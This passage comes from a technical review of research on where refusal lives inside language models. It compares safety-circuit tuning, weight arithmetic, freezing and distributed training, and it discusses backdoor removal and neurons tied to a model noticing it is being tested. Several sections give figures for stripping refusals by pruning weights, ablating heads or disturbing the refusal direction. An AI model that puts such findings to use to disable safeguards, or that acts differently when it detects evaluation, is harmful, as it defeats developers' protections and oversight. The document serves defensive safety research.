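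Training SN-Tune's neurons gave slightly lower attack success than training the circuit but far more over-refusal, including 86% in Llama. This was a harsh test for SN-Tune, because Zhao and colleagues trained for a single pass over 50 refusals, while Yu and colleagues trained both the same kind of neurons and the circuit for 16 passes over a dataset about 100 times as large. After circuit training, MMLU scores stayed within half a point of the original on average.

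The results do little to support the proposed explanation of the alignment tax. Training random neurons preserved general ability about as well as training the circuit did, and under DPO, ordinary LoRA had the highest GSM8K score. Limiting the update seems to protect the model's abilities whether or not the update is in the circuit.

### Circuit neurons against random neurons

To see whether the choice of neurons mattered, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds, once on the circuit and once on a random set of the same size. These are the average shares of HarmBench requests with which the models complied, next to the single LoRA run:

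| Model | Before training | Random neurons | Circuit | Ordinary LoRA, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

Training the circuit worked better than training random neurons in every model, by 7 to 15 points. In Llama, the worst circuit run (8.8%) beat the best of 18 runs with random neurons (11.3%). This is the strongest evidence so far that location can matter in safety training, since Shi and colleagues found a difference of less than two points in their vision-language model. Training random neurons still produced 63% to 79% of the circuit's improvement.

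The circuit's advantage over random neurons also depended on the training method. With DPO in Qwen, training random neurons led to the same attack success rate as training the circuit, but with less over-refusal (8% instead of 17.6%). With DPO in Mistral, training random neurons barely helped on HarmBench, leaving compliance at 37.7%, while training the circuit reduced it to 7.6%.

All four runs for a given model trained the same circuit. Given the 26% overlap, the obvious next experiment would be to extract several circuits and train each one. If they all beat random neurons by a similar margin, developers could use whichever one the search finds. In Qwen and Mistral, Yu and colleagues also trained different circuits from the ones they had tested by ablation. The trained circuit in Qwen had 3,594 neurons and the tested one had 9,972.

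A circuit that only generates refusals could produce these results. The extraction favours neurons that strongly influence whether the model refuses, so a small change to their weights has a large effect. Training the circuit would then be an efficient way to make the model refuse obvious harm, but it would not improve the model's judgement about difficult cases, which fits the poor result on the harmful lookalikes.

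### SafeSeek and Safety Circuit Tuning

The mask method comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier ICML paper with the same first author. Yu and colleagues searched over attention heads as well as MLP neurons, in chat models that already had safety training. They learned two masks at once, one for a small circuit that refuses and one for a large remainder that complies. The loss discourages overlap between the two but doesn't force them to be exact opposites.

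The researchers removed a different set of heads and neurons from the one they isolated. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9% and lowered MMLU by 5.5 points. The isolated circuit contained 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and its attack success rate was 0%. The first set is therefore necessary for refusal and the second is sufficient, although the paper describes both as the safety circuit. The researchers don't report removing random sets for comparison.

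The isolated circuit contains only about three of Llama's 1,024 attention heads, so very little information about the request can reach the start of the reply. Yu and colleagues tested the circuit only on harmful requests, where a network that refuses every prompt or writes nonsense would also have an attack success rate of 0%.

When the search covered only neurons, removing 0.32% of them had almost the same effect (96.1% attack success). Attack success reached only 60.2% when the search covered only attention heads, even though 8.9% of them were removed. This agrees with other evidence that MLP layers contribute more than attention to producing the refusal itself.

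They applied the same method to backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model by tampering with its training data. It appears only when the input contains a trigger. One backdoor made Llama refuse harmless requests. Removing 0.42% of the neurons cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a different dataset, while Llama's GSM8K score fell by half a point. Another backdoor, which made Llama mislabel news articles, was harder to remove and still worked 15% of the time, or 30% on a different dataset.

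The researchers did run the missing test on the isolated backdoor circuit. It produced the refusal on 100% of inputs with the trigger and on almost none without it, so it responds to the trigger instead of refusing every input. The training objective included both kinds of input. A similar objective for safety would use harmful and harmless requests.

Safety Circuit Tuning then trains only the weights in a circuit. Training the backdoor circuit on clean data brought the backdoor's success rate to 0% in Llama and Qwen3-8B, while leaving 98% and 94% of their parameters unchanged. Ordinary LoRA on the same data also reached 0%, and general ability was about the same (68.4% against 68.8% on GSM8K in Llama, down from 72.5%). The only advantage over LoRA here was therefore a smaller edit. Finding the circuit also requires examples with the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't know.

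For later fine-tuning, the researchers reversed the method by freezing the safety circuit and training the rest of the model to be more helpful. Fine-tuning for helpfulness can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless.

| Model | Harmless replies on AdvBench: before | Ordinary LoRA | Safety circuit frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% | 89.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |

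Freezing the circuit preserved most of the safety that LoRA lost, and GSM8K scores were about one point higher than with LoRA. However, the safety losses with LoRA were small, and AdvBench consists of direct requests, which are the easiest to refuse. The team doesn't report freezing random parts of the model for comparison, so it isn't clear that freezing this circuit in particular helped.

### Installing refusal for chosen categories

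Some developers want a model to refuse one kind of request that it normally answers, such as requests for legal opinions. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) do this in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* by adding a calculated difference to selected weights.

The method first ranks the output channels of the MLP layers, which are the entries of the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream. It runs the model on a harmful request followed by the opening of a refusal, then on the same request followed by the opening of a compliant answer. A channel ranks high if replacing its refusal-run activation with its compliant-run activation would change the next-token probabilities a lot. The method estimates this change from gradients at several steps between the two runs. It keeps the top 15% or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's parameters.

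The researchers then train two copies of the model on the same harmful requests, one to refuse and one to comply, and allow only the selected weights to change. If $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^+$ the refusing copy and $\theta^-$ the complying copy, the edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-).$$

If a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.53 in the refusing copy and 0.49 in the complying copy, the difference is 0.04, and with $\alpha = 2$ the edited weight is 0.58. The subtraction cancels anything that both copies learned, such as how the requests are worded. The edited model needs no extra software when it runs.

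Kasliwal and colleagues rank channels and call the selected ones a circuit, but they don't report testing whether those channels can produce refusals on their own, which the stricter definition of a circuit requires.

The experiments covered six Llama and Gemma models and requests involving crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. The edited models refused between 14% and 93% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and category, and between 0.6% and 15.8% of generic harmless ones. The method worked best for crime and hate, which the models already refused fairly often. MMLU scores changed by no more than 1.5 points in the two models examined most closely, but one edit lowered Llama's score on an instruction-following test by 8.5 points.

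For those two models, they also edited the lowest-ranked channels, with the same data, strength and number of channels. Averaged over the five categories, the refusal rates were:

| Channels edited | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Gemma-3-4B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| All | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |
| Highest-ranked | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
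| Lowest-ranked | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude from the Llama results that the ranking identifies causally relevant parts. The Gemma results hardly support this, because editing the lowest-ranked channels gave almost the same refusal rate as editing the highest-ranked ones, though with somewhat more over-refusal. Even in Llama, a stronger edit to the lowest-ranked channels might have closed some of the gap, since editing them caused almost no over-refusal at the strength used.

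The comparison with editing all channels is also confounded, because the unrestricted version used LoRA, more passes through the data and a different batch size. These differences could account for some of the lower over-refusal in Llama, which the paper attributes to the ranking alone. Most of the difference comes from the crime category, where over-refusal fell from 15.4% to 2.6%, but for sexual content it rose from 3.8% to 7.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

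The edits were not very selective between kinds of harm. After the crime edit, Llama refused 95% of 440 harmful requests across 44 categories, up from 75%, and refusals of sexual content rose from 67.5% to 97.5%. The aim was to install refusal for one category, though a developer who wants stricter refusals in general might welcome the broader effect.

The channels selected for different categories overlapped by 57% on average, compared with the 11% expected by chance. Kasliwal and colleagues see this as evidence of one shared subnetwork for refusal. But the ranking used the same refusal and compliance openings for every category, so some of the overlap may come from channels that produce those words.

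### Which groups did the work

*SafeEvo* and *SafeSeek* share their first author, Miao Yu, and another author, Kun Wang. Wang and Zhenhong Zhou, another *SafeSeek* author, also worked on Zhou and colleagues' study of safety heads in Llama 2. Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs worked on both Kasliwal and colleagues' method and Eswar and colleagues' comparison of ranking methods. So although these papers support one another on some points, they aren't independent confirmations.

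No one appears to have independently replicated Safety Circuit Alignment, Safety Circuit Tuning or circuit-restricted weight arithmetic. The nearest evidence comes from papers that locate refusal by other methods. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), ablating the top 1% of a circuit of heads and neurons lowered the share of safe replies to jailbreaks from 75% to 2% in Llama 3, but only from 54% to 40% in Llama 2. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that suppressing a set of safety features reduced refusals by nearly 50 points, while suppressing random features had no effect.

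These results make it more believable that small sets of components can control refusal in several models. They don't show whether training the masked circuits works better than training the whole model or random neurons. Testing this would require another group to run the published code on new models, with harmless requests in the training data and several independently extracted circuits.

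## Side effects, and whether safety should be concentrated or spread out

If a small part of a network produces its refusals, developers may be able to strengthen that part without changing the rest. But damaging that part, deliberately or by accident, may remove the refusals. Such a finding therefore supports two opposite recommendations, either to locate the important parts and edit them precisely or to train the model so that its refusals don't depend on any one small part.

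The first recommendation assumes that developers can change these parts without changing much else. The second assumes that extra parts protect the model. Both assumptions are only partly true.

### Safety-critical weights in Llama 2

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests and for little else. They scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The score estimates how much the model's prediction of the reply would change if the weight were zero. If $S^s(q)$ contains the top $q$% of weights for refusals and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$% for ordinary answers, the safety-critical weights are those in the first set but not the second:

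$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p).$$

Without this subtraction, removing the top-scoring safety weights from the 7-billion-parameter model also lowered its average accuracy on six tests of general ability from 58% to about 35%. With the subtraction, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. Removing about 2.5% of the "ranks", the independent patterns that make up a weight matrix, had a similar effect.

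They describe the effect on ability as mild. But guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so a fall from 58% to 50% would remove almost 40% of the model's advantage over guessing. They also counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which could include useless replies. Safety and general ability were therefore partly separable in Llama 2, though less cleanly than the headline figures suggest.

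The two sets of weights overlapped less in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, so a selective edit may be easier there.

### Freezing the important weights

Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing the weights that scored highest for safety would protect the model during later training. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on small numbers of ordinary instructions and measured its compliance with harmful requests:

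| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when fine-tuning used ten examples but hardly at all when it used 50 or 100, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism.

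Another, simpler possibility is that training changes the signal reaching a frozen weight. If a frozen weight of 0.5 receives an input of 4, it contributes 2 to the next step. If training changes an earlier layer so that the input falls to 1, the same weight contributes only 0.5. Something like the reverse happened in Qwen2.5-7B, where refusal neurons became more influential during chat training although their weights barely changed.

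Later results are more encouraging. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that freezing certain safety-critical components let models keep their safety while they adapted to new tasks. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety fell by no more than 1% after 1,000 steps of instruction tuning with the critical weights protected. The significance of such results depends on how much safety an unprotected model would lose in the same training. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with freezing a safety circuit, for example, ordinary LoRA reduced safety by fewer than five points even without freezing.

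These studies don't overturn the earlier result, because they chose the protected parts differently and trained on different data. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) still cites Wei and colleagues' test as evidence that freezing safety neurons doesn't generally prevent fine-tuning attacks. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports that freezing maintains baseline safety but limits how far a model can adapt. Freezing seems useful against accidental damage from ordinary training, but there is little reason to rely on it against someone trying to remove a model's refusals.

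### Looking for a part that affects only safety

A more general objection to precise editing is that there may be no part of the network that affects safety alone. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference. They then trained the safety-trained versions further on either mathematics problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

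The directions amplified the effects of both harmful and mathematics training. Compared with random directions, they led to more harmful replies after the harmful training and higher mathematics scores after the mathematics training. This suggests that they are not specific to safety, because safety-specific directions should have mattered much more for the harmful training. The researchers also trained models on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update along these directions. Harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together, so the removal did not selectively protect against harmful training.

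Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. However, they examined the largest changes from training, where general effects are most likely to appear. Wei and colleagues searched for weights with little role in ordinary answers, and these weights could account for a small part of the total change. The results are compatible if most of the change from safety training is general and a small remainder is fairly specific to refusal.

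The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that the localised components found so far support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

### Neurons for noticing a test also affect refusal

Safety and helpfulness share many neurons, so some side effects of editing are easy to predict, but others are less obvious. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, from November 2026, examined neurons linked to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators might want to suppress this recognition so that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use.

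The researchers compared neuron activity in the sentences of a model's written reasoning that mentioned a test with activity in the other sentences. They then held each of the neurons that differed most at its average level from the other sentences. Before this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons this way cut that share to at most 1.4% and didn't change scores on general-ability benchmarks. Doing the same to random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

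Refusals also fell, and the missing statements about being tested can't explain the whole drop. QwQ-32B may refuse more when it has just written that it is being tested, but refusals also fell on questions where it never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons.

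The neurons' output vectors also tended to have a component along the refusal direction. The researchers tried to preserve that component while suppressing the rest. If $\Delta$ is the change that the intervention makes to an MLP layer's output and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they applied only

$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r.$$

Suppose the intervention would move the output by −2 along the refusal direction and by 3 along another direction at right angles to it. The corrected version keeps the 3 and discards the −2, so the layer's output along the refusal direction does not change.

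This restored about half of the lost refusals while mentions of a test stayed near zero. On the SorryBench benchmark, the researchers attribute 48% to 57% of the fall in refusals to the neurons' direct effect on the refusal direction and only 4% to 10% to the missing mentions of a test. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from weaker unstated recognition of the test or from other internal changes. With fewer than 10,000 neurons, the estimate of the direct effect was too uncertain to rule out zero.

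Changing fewer neurons avoided much of the problem. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, changing only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced mentions of a test and left refusals close to their normal level. Changing more neurons could reduce mentions only slightly further, but refusals kept declining. Developers who edit neurons should therefore look for the smallest edit that works, and measure behaviours that seem unrelated to its purpose.

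The refusal analysis covers only QwQ-32B, and a single average direction may miss other signals that contribute to refusal. Still, the partial success of the correction shows that selecting whole neurons can be too coarse for a precise edit. The same neuron can affect two behaviours through different components of the vector it adds, so developers may need to preserve one component while changing another.

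### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (August 2025) found that refusal in four chat models depended on a small group of attention heads, many of them the same for different harmful requests. It treated this concentration as a weakness and proposed training the models so that refusal would survive the loss of some of these heads.

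Attention head dropout randomly switches heads off during training. Each head has a 50% chance of being off at any step, and the method doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the average signal the same. If a refusal needed eight particular heads, all eight would be on in only one step out of 256 ($0.5^8 = 1/256$). The model can reduce its training loss only by learning to refuse with many different combinations of heads.

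The training data included 256 harmful instructions with each model's own replies. To protect other abilities, the researchers also trained each model on its own replies to harmless instructions, keeping all attention heads on. They gave these harmless examples 80% of the weight in the training loss.

After this training, harmful replies increased much more gradually as the researchers disabled more heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. The table shows harmful replies, averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, and over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard.

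| Model | Harmful replies, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 72.3% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 81.1% | 23.0% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 93.5% → 0.3% | 62.6% → 60.2% | 75.7% → 75.7% |
| Qwen | 95.3% → 1.0% | 54.3% → 54.2% | 50.3% → 49.9% |
| Qwen2 | 93.8% → 8.4% | 14.5% → 13.3% | 73.2% → 73.0% |

The gain in robustness is large and the side effects are small. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points, and over-refusal hardly changed, although it was already very high in three of the models. Qwen2 remained the weakest model, giving harmful replies to 21% of jailbreaks of one kind.

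The table compares the trained models with the originals, so it doesn't separate the effect of switching off heads from that of more safety training. A model trained on the same examples with every head on would be a better comparison. The slower decline in refusal when heads are disabled is more direct evidence that refusal had spread, but extra training could also have contributed by strengthening the refusal signal everywhere.

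### Many sufficient sets can still fail together

Different methods can raise refusal by changing almost entirely different parts of a model. This doesn't show that models already have enough redundancy, because we can learn little about how much damage a behaviour can survive from the number of sets of parts that can produce it.

The number of neurons a model can lose and still refuse depends on how far their combined strength exceeds the level needed for refusal. Suppose 40 neurons each push towards refusal with a strength of 1, and the model refuses when the total reaches 30. Any 30 of the neurons are sufficient, which gives almost 850 million sufficient sets, yet disabling any 11 stops the model from refusing. If each neuron's strength were doubled, the model could lose 25 and still refuse, with no increase in the number of neurons that promote refusal.

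Real models can depend even more on particular parts. In their review of earlier work, Eswar and colleagues note one published account in which a single MLP neuron is sufficient for refusal.

*No Single Neuron of Failure* tested ordinary and deliberately redundant models by removing neurons that supported refusal. Its training method, distributed safety alignment, keeps 8,000 of the most important refusal neurons off throughout training and randomly drops 15% of the activity of the others. All neurons are on again when the model is used. The researchers compared it with conventional safety training by RLHF and with SafeNeuron, an earlier method that freezes safety neurons so that others learn to refuse. They also disturbed the refusal direction itself, which none of the methods had trained against. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that succeeded:

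| Model and training | Intact | Refusal neurons removed | Refusal direction disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 4.5% | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLHF | 0% | 78.3% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SafeNeuron | 0% | 58.5% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distributed | 0% | 2.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 1.9% | 56.2% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RLHF | 0.6% | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SafeNeuron | 0.3% | 6.4% | 36.1% |
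| Llama-3.2-3B, distributed | 0% | 2.2% | 5.4% |

Distributed training made Qwen far more resistant to the loss of neurons, but disturbing the refusal direction still broke refusal almost completely, with a 92.3% failure rate. The paper's description of its method as "competitive" under this test is too favourable.

The likely reason is that the neurons all push the residual stream in the same direction. Even though thousands of neurons can contribute to refusal independently, disturbing that shared direction removes all their contributions at once. Training the model with some neurons removed helps it cope with such losses, but doesn't specifically encourage it to develop a second direction.

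Llama did much better when the direction was disturbed, and even its original version was less affected than Qwen's. Llama may rely more on other directions, though this experiment doesn't test that.

Most of the gain in Qwen seems to come from stronger refusal training rather than redundancy, as the example with doubled neuron strengths would suggest. After neuron removal, attack success was 89.1% for the original model and 2.9% with the full method. Training on the same task without switching off neurons, or with only one of the two kinds of disturbance, reduced it to between 6.7% and 12.1%. But the RLHF model still failed on 78.3% of requests, so the kind of safety training matters a great deal.

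The distributed Qwen model largely kept its general ability after the researchers removed the refusal neurons. It scored 81.8% on GSM8K and still answered every harmless request in their test, so it hadn't become safe by refusing everything.

*NeuronGuard*, which keeps updating its list of safety neurons, provides similar evidence from models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks. When the researchers pruned safety neurons from Llama, attacks succeeded 4% of the time with the method and 89% without a defence. The rate was 29% when the list was fixed, which supports updating it. The method lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 3 points and Qwen's by 7, so spreading safety out can make a model worse at maths.

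The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that its method lowers an upper bound on attack success. The proof treats each of $s$ safety neurons as independently exploitable with probability $\alpha$, so the chance that an attacker can exploit at least one is $1-(1-\alpha)^s$. With 20 neurons and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 64%. If training makes the model robust to losing 16 of them, only four remain exploitable and the chance falls to 19%. The proof also assumes that the attacker disturbs only the safety neurons, so it doesn't cover a disturbance to a direction that all of them share.

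### Using location to spread safety

Distributed training still depends on finding the important neurons, because those are the ones it switches off. Precise localisation can therefore help developers make safety less concentrated, but they have to change much more of the model. *No Single Neuron of Failure* trained about 75% of the model's parameters, while targeted tuning often changes less than 1%.

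Whether spreading out refusal is worthwhile depends partly on who can change the model. Anyone can alter the internal activity of an open-weight model, so its developer has a strong reason to spread refusal over neurons, heads and directions. Users of a model with private weights can't remove its neurons directly, but their prompts can still suppress heads, and fine-tuning for a new task can accidentally weaken refusals. For such a model, robustness to jailbreaks and later training matters more than robustness to the removal of thousands of neurons.
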